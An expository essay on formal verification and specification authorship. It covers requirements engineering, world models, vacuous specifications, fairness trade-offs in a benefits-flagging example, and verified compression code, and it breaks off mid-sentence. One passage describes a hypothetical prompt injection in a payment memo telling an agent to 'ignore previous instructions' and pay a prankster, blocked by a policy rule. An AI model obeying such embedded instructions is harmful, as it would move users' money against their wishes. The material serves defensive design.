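# Who writes the specification when AI systems are formally verified

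## What a formal guarantee proves and what it takes for granted

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system behaves as specified. The specification is an exact description, usually in a logical language, of the behaviour that counts as acceptable. A formal guarantee is a proof that the system meets its specification under stated assumptions, and a program called a proof checker normally checks each step. Testing gives a weaker assurance because it shows only how a program behaves on the inputs tried, whereas a proof covers every input the specification admits, including those nobody would have thought to try.

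For decades, formal verification took too much work for almost anyone outside research. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) cites the seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI models now write proofs of this kind, which makes the older question of what exactly they prove much more pressing.

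### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names three components that a guarantee about an AI system would need. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The verifier supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, pursues the same idea.

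A formal guarantee about outcomes holds only relative to a world model. Without one, it is possible to prove only facts about inputs and outputs, such as that the controller sends a braking signal when it receives a certain camera image. To prove that the car stops before it reaches the child, which is what most people care about, someone has to write down how brakes, tyres, wet roads and children behave. The proof then holds for the road as written down. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, one should expect the specification to hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 37%, even when the proof has no flaws.

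One worry is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every strategy for making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems right, because people can dispute an assumption once it is explicit. But the reply does little to address assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

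### From the program to the world

Requirements engineering, the study of how to work out what a system should do before anyone builds it, had reached a similar picture by the 1990s. Zave and Michael Jackson gave it its standard form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). A course page that draws on their paper, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, lists the pieces. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true. A domain assumption, W, describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, S, is something a programmer can implement directly, and its purpose is to help bring R about. If P is the program, two things have to hold:

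- P satisfies S.
- S, W ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from S and W by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the world. (The letter for W varies: *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), for instance, has K.)

R can't simply be the specification, because the machine usually has no access to the things R describes. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone pressed the button. The control software cannot observe the car's position, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. S therefore refers only to the motor and the sensors. It requires the software to switch the motor off, when the car is on its way up, as soon as the sensor at the requested floor comes on. The remaining facts are in W. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches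 below the floor and a quarter of an inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The motor goes off when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, so the car stops a quarter of an inch below it, which is close enough.

If the brake wears until the car travels 10 inches instead of 8, the car stops 1.75 inches too high and passengers trip on the way out. The program still satisfies S, and any proof that it does is still valid.

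Things can therefore go wrong in four places. The program can have a bug, so that P does not satisfy S, which is the failure a formal guarantee rules out. The reasoning from S and W to R can have a gap. W can be false. And R can be the wrong thing to want. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, uses an aircraft example of Jackson's in which the reasoning is sound but W is false. The requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, be available only while the plane is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors on the wheels send pulses. The domain assumptions are that pulses come exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw.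 The flight computer failed to detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook lists this as one major factor among several, and his account involves no formal proof. Proving that the software in his example met its specification would not have helped, because the mistake was in W. R could also be wrong, since it forbids using reverse thrust to back away from a gate, which pilots might need to do.

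Here, verification means showing that the system meets the specification, and validation means showing that a system that meets it gives people what they need. Easterbrook also counts the deduction from S and W to R as verification, since it too is a matter of logic, though he adds that people usually check it by hand, if at all. If the specification is precise enough, whether P satisfies S does not depend on who checks. Deciding whether W is true and R is right takes judgement, and competent people can disagree. Easterbrook imagines a door that opens to a password. It keeps strangers out of an office, where people remember their passwords and keep them to themselves, but it fails in a care home, where residents forget their passwords and share them with each other. The software and the specification are the same in both buildings, and the failure comes from a false assumption about the residents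 that someone who worked in the care home would have spotted.

### The sorting program that returns nothing

Specifications also go wrong in simpler ways. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order. Formally, for any two positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j.

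A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list is useless, but it satisfies the specification for every possible input. An empty list has no positions, so no two positions break the rule. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, and a proof checker will accept a short proof that the program meets the specification.

The usual repair adds a second clause requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without "the same number of times", a program could sort the payments 50, 50 and 20 into 20 and 50, and somebody would go unpaid. But a customer with a list of postcodes to visit might want the repeats dropped, so logic does not determine which program is right.

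Specifications with this kind of hole also turn up in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for code together with a proof. The researchers inspected a sample of the specifications they had translated between languages and found a handful that admitted trivial solutions. Some had lost content in an AI translation, and others were already incomplete when people wrote them.

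### Four kinds of specification for AI

The simplest kind constrains the inputs and outputs of a neural network. For a network that labels photographs of road signs, a typical property is that if no pixel in a given photograph of a stop sign changes by more than a small amount ε, the label stays the same: f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within ε of x at each pixel. This needs no world model. But the property doesn't cover larger changes, and mud on the sign can change pixels by far more than ε. If the network mislabels the original photograph, the property requires the same wrong label for every image within ε of it.

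Rules for vehicles have to deal with time, so engineers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) use the rule "Always [If Pedestrian Crossing then Brake]" for an automated braking system, together with the domain assumption that the crossing is visible. "Pedestrian crossing" can mean the painted stripes or a person walking over them, and a car that uses the first meaning will brake at an empty crossing. Bennaceur and colleagues then tested the system in a driving simulator, without proving it correct, and varied the pedestrians and the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, who look small to the camera, and in some with bad weather. Existing traffic law can be too imprecise to turn directly into a formula. *On Specifying for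 Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, under which a driver who has overtaken should return to the left-hand lane promptly, but without cutting in on anyone. To express this as a formula, someone has to choose a distance or a time.

A language-model agent, a program that uses tools such as email or a bank account on someone's behalf, can work under a policy, which is a set of rules about which actions it may take. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, proposes that software check each of the agent's plans against formalized business rules and that no plan run until it passes. One such rule might allow payments only to recipients the account holder has approved. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a prankster named Tom who types, in the memo field of a payment, an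 instruction to ignore previous instructions and pay him $1,000. The rule blocks this payment if Tom is not an approved recipient. If he is, the rule allows it, so the policy also needs a limit on amounts.

Finally, a contract for AI-written code states what conditions the code's inputs must meet and what the code must do when they meet them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent, with minimal human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The agent then proved that, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) gives back the original.

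The theorem is impressive, but it would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both leave their input unchanged and so save no space. De Moura's team had other evidence against such a trivial implementation, since the Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests. The agent added the size limit without any engineer asking for it, and picked a bound big enough to finish the proof, so an AI system wrote one clause of the specification. In a later version, which Lean (2026) presented in June, the data must fit within a maximum output size that is a parameter of the theorem, instead of a fixed gigabyte.

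### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof relies on that nobody has proved. It includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the hardware that runs them, and the world model if there is one.

The checker is probably the smallest concern. De Moura describes a core of a few thousand lines, small enough for a person to audit completely, and the Lean project lists several independent versions, in different programming languages, that can check one another's results. Axioms, the statements a proof uses without proving, are a greater concern, and proofs about real software can use many of them. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attaches formal specifications and proofs to 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. One report concerned a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires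 the frame to fit tightly around every point. The proof that the repaired code does this takes it as an axiom that an older function, which the repair calls, returns all the points in order. Ma and colleagues tested such axioms on large numbers of inputs but did not prove them. They also had to translate between Python, the language of the original programs, and the languages of their proof tools. For two of their three tools, an AI agent wrote a Python stand-in for the verified code, and they call this translation the weakest link in the guarantee.

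### Why it matters more who the author is

AI models have become good at the proof work that used to take 20 person-years. In tests that Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025, models produced code and a valid proof for 82% of specifications in Dafny, the easiest of three proof languages, and for 27% in Lean. In *Vero* (2026), a harder benchmark built from whole software repositories, GPT-5.5 passed 87.3% of the specifications but completed entire repositories much less often. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system, with 1.6 million lines of proof development. If the checker accepts the proof, a person needs to examine only the top-level theorem and the axioms it depends on, which the project's tools list automatically.

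AI models already write specifications too, with mixed results. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification for each bug, the share it fixed rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. The researchers reported that 56% of these specifications passed their audit, but their breakdown suggests the pass rate was below half, since 51% failed where the model had fixed the bug and 92% failed where it had not. The typical fault was the empty-list fault, in which the formula specified only part of the required behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) similarly finds that translating programming puzzles into formal specifications is within reach for AI models but brittle.

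Better models will presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but Ma and colleagues point out that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches an intention stated in ordinary language, because the intention is not a formula. A person has to read the specification and judge whether it matches, and people often misread formulas. Even a perfect translation into a formula doesn't help when the people concerned want different things. De Moura asks "who decides what 'correct' means?" and observes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values as well as logic.

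The specification author is whoever has the power to decide what the specification says, which may not be the person or AI model that types the formula. Most often it is the developers, who know what the machine can sense and do. If they let an AI agent choose a bound, they are still responsible for it. Domain experts, such as nurses, lawyers or pilots, know the field where the system will work, and Jackson recommends going over the domain assumptions with them. Regulators and standards bodies write rules for many systems at once, so far mostly in prose. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software written by AI agents, treats a mismatch between the specification and the published standard as the largest remaining risk and suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications themselves. The people a system affects, such as the pedestrian at the crossing or the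 care-home resident at the locked door, may never choose to use it or pay for it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation, which would give these people a part in writing the specification.

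## What a specification decides, and how another author changes the verdict

Suppose a public agency wants a tool that reads benefit claims and flags some of them for investigation. (The tool is invented, though Amsterdam has tried out a welfare algorithm with a similar purpose.) Before anyone can prove that it behaves acceptably, the specification author has to settle at least seven things:

- Whose harm counts. A wrongful payment costs taxpayers money, and a wrongful flag can cost a family its rent. The author decides whether the claimant's children, or the landlord, come into it at all.
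- Which quantity to measure. The agency cares about wrongful claims, but its records show only the claims that investigators found to be wrongful. Risk scores for criminal defendants have a similar gap. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, take reoffending to mean a future arrest, and not everyone who commits a crime gets arrested.
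- Where the threshold lies. "Few wrongful flags" needs a number, and the number depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For defendants, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that missing a future offender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as wrongly rating someone high-risk.
- Under what conditions the tool will work. Error rates from last year's claims carry over to next year only if the claimants are similar, which is a domain assumption. A recession or a new application form could make it false.
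- Where the system ends. The software raises a flag, and then a caseworker either reads the file carefully or stops the payment that afternoon. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, borrow from systems engineering the idea that safety comes from the way components interact, and they count people and procedures among the components. If the specification ends at the flag, no proof will cover the payment.
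- Which exceptions to allow. The agency may want to flag a few claims at random, to check what the tool misses, or to spare claimants who are in hospital and can't answer letters.
- What happens when the tool cannot meet the rule. The agency could switch it off, flag fewer people, or carry on and report the breach.

An author who skips one of these decisions has usually still made it. If the specification lists no exceptions, there are none.

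### Five specifications for one tool

Suppose the tool has processed 1,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B, and someone has found out which claims were wrongful.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims the tool flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongful claims it missed | 40 | 20 |
| Valid claims it flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Valid claims it left alone | 720 | 810 |

Here is how it does against five specifications, the last of which has two readings.

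| Specification | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is right about at least 85% of claims | 88% | 89% | Passes (88.5% overall) |
| It finds at least 80% of wrongful claims | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| It flags the same share of valid claims in each group | 10% | 10% | Passes |
| At most one flagged person in three did nothing wrong | 33% | 53% | Passes in A, fails in B |
| Four-fifths rule, applied to the share flagged | 24% | 17% | Fails (17/24 = 0.71) |
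| Four-fifths rule, applied to the share left alone | 76% | 83% | Passes (76/83 = 0.92) |

The company selling the tool might well ask for accuracy, which is a single number and easy to advertise. Accuracy is a poor specification here because 1,700 of the 2,000 claims are valid. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right 85% of the time and would pass, like the empty list in the sorting example.

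A finance ministry would more likely require the tool to find 80% of wrongful claims, since the ministry pays for them. A tool that flags every claimant would meet that requirement. The ministry has no particular reason to notice this flaw, because the harm would fall on claimants.

An organisation that speaks for group A might ask for equal false-positive rates, meaning that the tool flags the same share of valid claims in both groups. Group A gets more flags than group B, and the organisation wants to know that group A's members with valid claims aren't more likely to be flagged than group B's. The tool passes this test, but so would one that flagged half of all valid claims in each group.

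The caseworkers who have to open the files, or a lawyer for someone who was investigated for nothing, could reasonably want most flags to be worth opening, so this specification allows at most one in three flagged people to have done nothing wrong. Group B fails because 90 of its 170 flagged people did nothing wrong, and a caseworker who trusts the flag will be mistaken more often than not. Group A passes at exactly the limit, with 80 out of 240.

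An equality regulator might use the four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that the rule comes from US employment law and has become a general convention in fairness research. If members of a protected group are selected less than four-fifths as often as members of the group that does best, the rule treats the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Job applicants want to be selected, but nobody wants a benefits agency to select them for investigation, so the closer analogue is the share of people the tool does not flag. The tool passes on that measure, but it fails on the same data if the specification's author replaces "selected" with "flagged" in the rule. The closer analogue is not obviously the better test. If a tool flagged 5% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of the shares not flagged would be 0.96, well above the 80%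 threshold, although people in the first group were five times as likely to face an investigation.

The four-fifths rule also shows how a verdict can change when the author does. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has used for decades to apply employment discrimination law. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. The commission then sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and noted that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. A proof that a hiring tool meets the four-fifths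 rule would still hold if the guidelines were rescinded, but employers might no longer have a legal reason to want it.

### Why no author can have everything

A better tool can pass some of the tests, but others conflict arithmetically, so no tool can pass them all.

The groups differ in their base rate, which is the share of claims that are wrongful: 20% in A and 10% in B. Call the base rate p. Let t be the share of wrongful claims that the tool finds and f the false-positive rate. Out of everyone in a group, the tool rightly flags a fraction p·t and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − p)·f. Precision, the share of flagged people whose claims really are wrongful, is therefore

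precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

It's easier to see what is going on if one divides the right flags by the wrong ones:

precision / (1 − precision) = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

In both groups t is 80% and f is 10%, so t/f is 8. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 1/4, which gives two right flags for every wrong one. In group B it is 1/9, which gives eight right flags for every nine wrong ones. This difference in precision comes entirely from the base rates. Whenever base rates differ while t and f match, precision must differ too, unless the tool never flags a valid claim or never finds a wrongful one. Chouldechova derived the same relation, written as a formula for the false-positive rate.

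To match group A's precision in group B while still finding 80 wrongful claims there, the tool could wrongly flag only 40 valid claims, a false-positive rate of 4.4%. People with valid claims in group A would then be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B, and the organisation that speaks for them would have grounds to complain. If the false-positive rate in group B stays at 10%, matching group A's precision is impossible, because the tool would have to find 180 wrongful claims and group B has only 100.

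The arithmetic rules out equal precision, but the caseworkers asked only for a ceiling, which a better tool could meet. If the tool wrongly flagged 4.4% of valid claims in both groups, keeping the false-positive rates equal, and still found 80% of the wrongful ones, precision would be 82% in A and 67% in B. An author who asks for a good enough result in each group can sometimes get it even when equal results are impossible.

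Under the four-fifths rule on flags, a more accurate tool does worse. A perfect tool would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and fail with a ratio of 0.5. The share of a group that the tool flags is f + p·(t − f). If t and f match across groups and p does not, the shares are equal only when t equals f, meaning the tool flags people at random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. If the tool in the example had equal error rates across groups and found 80% of wrongful claims, it would have to flag at least 18.5% of valid claims in each group to pass. It would then wrongly flag about 314 people instead of 170.

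A well-known public dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, arose because two organisations judged it against different specifications. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with a high-risk rating went on to reoffend at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both claims using ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, a score that passed Northpointe's test was bound to fail ProPublica's.

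Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. In each group, 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% should turn out to have the property in question, and the same should hold for every other score. People who turn out to have the property should receive the same average score in each group, and so should people who turn out not to have it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a panel of human caseworkers. Methods for combining conflicting demands don't remove this limit. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which condition to give up.

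Some researchers think people have made too much of these theorems. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of error rates and precision that are arithmetically possible when the groups may differ by a few percentage points, and found a great many, though fewer at base rates of 10% and 20% than at 40% and 50%. They also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three tests within a small margin, and found at least one in 29 of 32 cases. That result is a little weaker than it sounds, because their search could use the true outcomes, which a real tool has to predict.

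Someone also has to choose the margin. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 45 people in group B instead of 90, and nothing else changed. It would find 80% of wrongful claims in both groups, and for groups A and B respectively, its false-positive rates would be 10% and 5% and its precision 67% and 64%. Every gap would be within five points. Yet people with valid claims would be twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, which is roughly the disparity that ProPublica objected to. When the rates are low, a margin in percentage points can allow a large relative difference. Bell and colleagues say that practitioners should fix the margin in advance and consult stakeholders and subject experts about it. That seems right, but it means returning to the people who disagreed.

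Another way out is to question the base rates, which may partly reflect how they were measured. If investigators have looked harder at group A for years, they will have found more cases there. But equalising the base rates in the data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues did this by resampling hiring data. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a gap of about 10%.

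The rule can also change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show that if people adjust their behaviour to the consequences of a flag, an institution can set those consequences so that the groups' base rates become equal, which makes equal error rates compatible with equal precision. But it may have to punish the same flag more heavily in one group than in the other. In the example, the agency might have to fine people in group A more until their wrongful claims fell to 10%. Many claimants would find that much less fair than unequal precision. It also wouldn't work on people who make wrongful claims because they misread the form. Penn and Patty say explicitly that they are exposing a trade-off, and that the statistical tests don't settle whose errors matter or how harm grows with a mistake.

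Adding more tests doesn't help either. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes any number of tests of a given kind will fail another test of that kind. But these tests can check for nearly any difference between the groups' data, including differences nobody would mind. The theorem therefore rules out a checklist that certifies fairness in general. A checklist can still certify fairness on particular differences, but someone has to decide which ones matter.

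### Whether anyone can specify harm

All the specifications described so far refer to things that can be counted. Critics of formal guarantees for AI doubt that harm can be counted. One critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that we should not expect strong guarantees that drones will never harm people, or proofs that chatbots will never misinform them. Others say that the open world will always produce events that no specification covers.

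Ammann, who worked on the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues, in effect, that nobody has to define harm, only to name the states that the system must stay out of in a particular use. A separate specification can cover what the system should achieve. One of Ammann's examples is DNA synthesis. Dickson holds that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that to guarantee that a virus won't infect people, one need only check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, by modelling each of them against each protein on the cell's surface. Ammann admits that this is beyond current capabilities, but it is a far smaller job than simulating a body.

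The example is useful partly because of what it leaves out. Ammann concedes that the rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, so somebody has decided that the patients who need them should go without them for everyone else's safety. A virus that destroyed the wheat harvest would pass, since the rule concerns only human cells. One could add a clause about wheat, and then perhaps one about bees. Each clause is precise, and a proof could cover it, but the critics are still right that no proof could show the list is complete.

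Ammann's second way to avoid a general definition of safety is to pair the advanced system with a simple, cautious backup. The proof then has to show only that the advanced system never reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. This works for a drone that can land, but less well for the benefits agency, which has no neutral state to fall back to. Whoever picks the agency's backup decides who is harmed by delays: claimants, if payments stop until a person has looked at the file, or taxpayers, if payments continue.

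Some rules for the benefits tool fit the approach well. The agency could prove, for example, that its software never breaks the rule "No payment stops until a caseworker has recorded a decision". That proof would not show whether the caseworker read the file before clicking. Ammann grants that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are so many people that their behaviour averages out. Ammann also grants that it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and so concedes Dickson's point about misinformation. The approach could still apply to electrical grids, supply chains and a good deal of software, where the critics' objection is much weaker.

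Dobbe and colleagues raise a more philosophical concern about vagueness. In the benefits example, the word "wrongful" is vague. A claimant who doesn't report €5 from her sister has surely not made a wrongful claim, and one who hides a salary has, but it is unclear where the line between them falls. Some philosophers hold that there is an exact amount and we just don't know it, in which case more information should help. According to Dobbe and colleagues, developers who try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour make the same assumption. Others hold that no fact settles the matter, so any line is a choice among values with no common measure, and people may refuse the whole scheme. Still others hold that the answer depends on how a community uses the word, and caseworkers may not use it as claimants do. Dobbe and colleagues place research on fairness metrics in this last group,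 and complain that it leaves the problem to developers or stakeholders without resolving it.

Despite this vagueness, a specification can say "more than €50 in a month". Legislators draw similar lines for voting ages and speed limits, and a proof is just as valid with an arbitrary line as with a wise one. But vagueness makes it impossible to prove that the line is in the right place. Dobbe and colleagues claim only that formalism alone can't resolve the vagueness. Their remedy is deliberation, including a channel through which people can dissent from the specification and have it changed.

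The two sides agree on this point more than they seem to. Ammann sees it as an advantage that formal specifications are explicit and that different people can audit them. A claimant who thinks €50 is too low can object to the figure, whereas with a tool that had learned from past investigations, she might never find out what the threshold was. But objecting helps her only if the agency publishes the figure and someone who can change it listens.

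## When the developers write it

Developers write most specifications, often because nobody else knows enough about the program to do it. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives a small example, in which a programmer wrote a Lean program to unpack files compressed in the Zstandard format. The format relies on a table of numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol and specifies how many bits to read next and what to add to them to get the number of the next state. The table works only if, for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there. In an example with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, the symbol B has five states, which lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15 respectively, with no gaps or overlaps.

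The programmer stated this property and three simpler ones: the table has the right size, each symbol has the right number of states for its frequency, and no state leads outside the table. Several language models could prove all four in about 20 minutes, though they had to change some of the table-building code. Fast decoding code depends on these properties, but someone who just wants to open a file would never think to ask for them. In most programming languages, developers can only record them in a comment.

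The four properties still allow many mistakes. If someone shuffled the rows of the table, all four would hold, but the decoder would turn other people's files into nonsense, because the Zstandard standard fixes the order of the rows. The theorem also applies only when the function produces a table, so a function that never produced one would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfies the sorting rule. The programmer also ran ordinary tests against three sample tables from the standard, which would catch either mistake.

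Developers can also revise a specification quickly, which matters because first attempts are often wrong. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* points out that a wrong assumption tends to show up as a step that nobody can prove. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes 1,595 sessions in which AI agents worked on part of a widely used compression library. People kept authority over the specifications, and whenever they approved a revision, the agents updated the proofs to match. This would not work if changing a bound required a meeting. The project ended with 22 theorems and exposed a case, involving empty input, in which the C language puts no limits on what the program may do.

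*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an AI workflow that studies existing code and writes both the specifications and the proofs, with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, it produced more than 1,200 theorems. It also found real bugs in a drone autopilot, so its specifications did more than restate what the code already did. But code is a poor guide to what its developers overlooked, because it may contain no trace of a case they never considered.

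### What developers specify for neural networks

Nobody can read off a neural network's internal assumptions, so developers have to specify something else. They often choose local robustness, the property from the stop-sign example, which requires that small changes to the pixels not change the label. This is convenient because a developer needs only the network, some labelled pictures and a value for ε, and doesn't have to consult anyone who knows about roads. In research, ε is often 2 or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Researchers chose these values more by convention than by measuring how much mud changes a picture of a sign.

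ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has a more ambitious set of properties. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the system, which originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in far less space. The networks take the position, heading and speed of another aircraft and output either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues published ten properties of these networks, together with Reluplex, a tool for checking them. Two of the five, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped develop the networks.

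One of the ten properties says that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost straight at the drone, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet per second or more. The requirement is reasonable, but at those speeds the two aircraft meet in less than a second, so the advice comes too late to do much good. The property also constrains only the network's output, so a network that always output "strong left turn" would satisfy it, whether or not turning left helped. To prove that the aircraft miss each other, someone has to add a world model of how they fly, which Julian and Kochenderfer did in later work.

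The ACAS Xu properties have long been used as a benchmark. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verification tools, still included them in 2024, along with image classifiers under small perturbations, controllers that have to keep a system stable, and networks that predict settings for a power grid. The teams that enter the tools propose many of the benchmarks themselves. They need problems hard enough to separate the tools and easy enough for some tool to solve. This is a sensible way to run a competition, but the resulting benchmarks give little indication of what a pilot would ask for.

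### Attacking a verified compressor

The specification for lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, came from its developer. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer used an AI agent to look for security holes in lean-zip in April 2026. The programmer first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified.

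The agent spent about 19 hours running 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software mutated inputs. They ran the code 105,823,818 times through six routes, which included opening ZIP files and decompressing raw data. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory faults, such as overflowing buffers or use of memory the program had already released, in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip. Without knowing about the proofs, it called this one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

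That is a very good result, but the round-trip theorem probably explains little of it. The theorem isn't about memory, and it covers only compressed data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker can send anything. The agent itself attributed the result to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory faults whatever theorem the developers choose to prove.

The agent did find two faults elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which opens ZIP files. Nobody had proved any theorems about this parser. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by first comparing the listed size with the actual size of the file.

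The other fault was in the Lean runtime, C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, it comes out as 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes, and the program could write far past them into adjacent memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this too. Every version of Lean had the fault until Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April. Because the runtime is part of the trusted base, no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the fault.

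The archive parser is the more useful example for anyone choosing who should write a specification. People use such a library to open files from strangers, so they might well have listed "a malicious file must not crash it" among their first requirements. The round-trip property fits in one line and makes an elegant theorem. Developers probably favor properties like that, and an AI agent working with little guidance may too.

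The round-trip theorem allows a trivial compressor that just copies its input, but other theorems probably rule it out. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the proofs also cover DEFLATE, the format at the core of zlib. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide for AI agents, outlines the same kind of proof for DEFLATE, though it doesn't mention lean-zip. In that proof, separate theorems for different compression levels show that the encoder's output has a particular bit structure. A function that copied its input would write different bits, so it wouldn't satisfy those theorems.

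Even those theorems don't require the output to be smaller. At level 0, the encoder in the guide stores the data uncompressed. The developers couldn't add a rule that the output must always be shorter than the input. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shrank all of them would turn two different files into the same output, and no decompressor could recover both. Users want ordinary files to shrink. "Ordinary" describes the files people have, so developers can test this requirement on samples, but they can't prove it without making an assumption about those files.

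### Correct code, wrong specification

Lean-zip's specification left things out, but in another case from 2026, the developers wrote something false. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptography library that includes ML-KEM. This method lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A public US standard, FIPS 203, defines it. To prove its code correct, Cryspen wrote a formal version of the standard in F*, a language for programs and proofs.

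One step of ML-KEM stores numbers in d bits to save space and later expands them again. To expand x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A computer can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and then rounding down:

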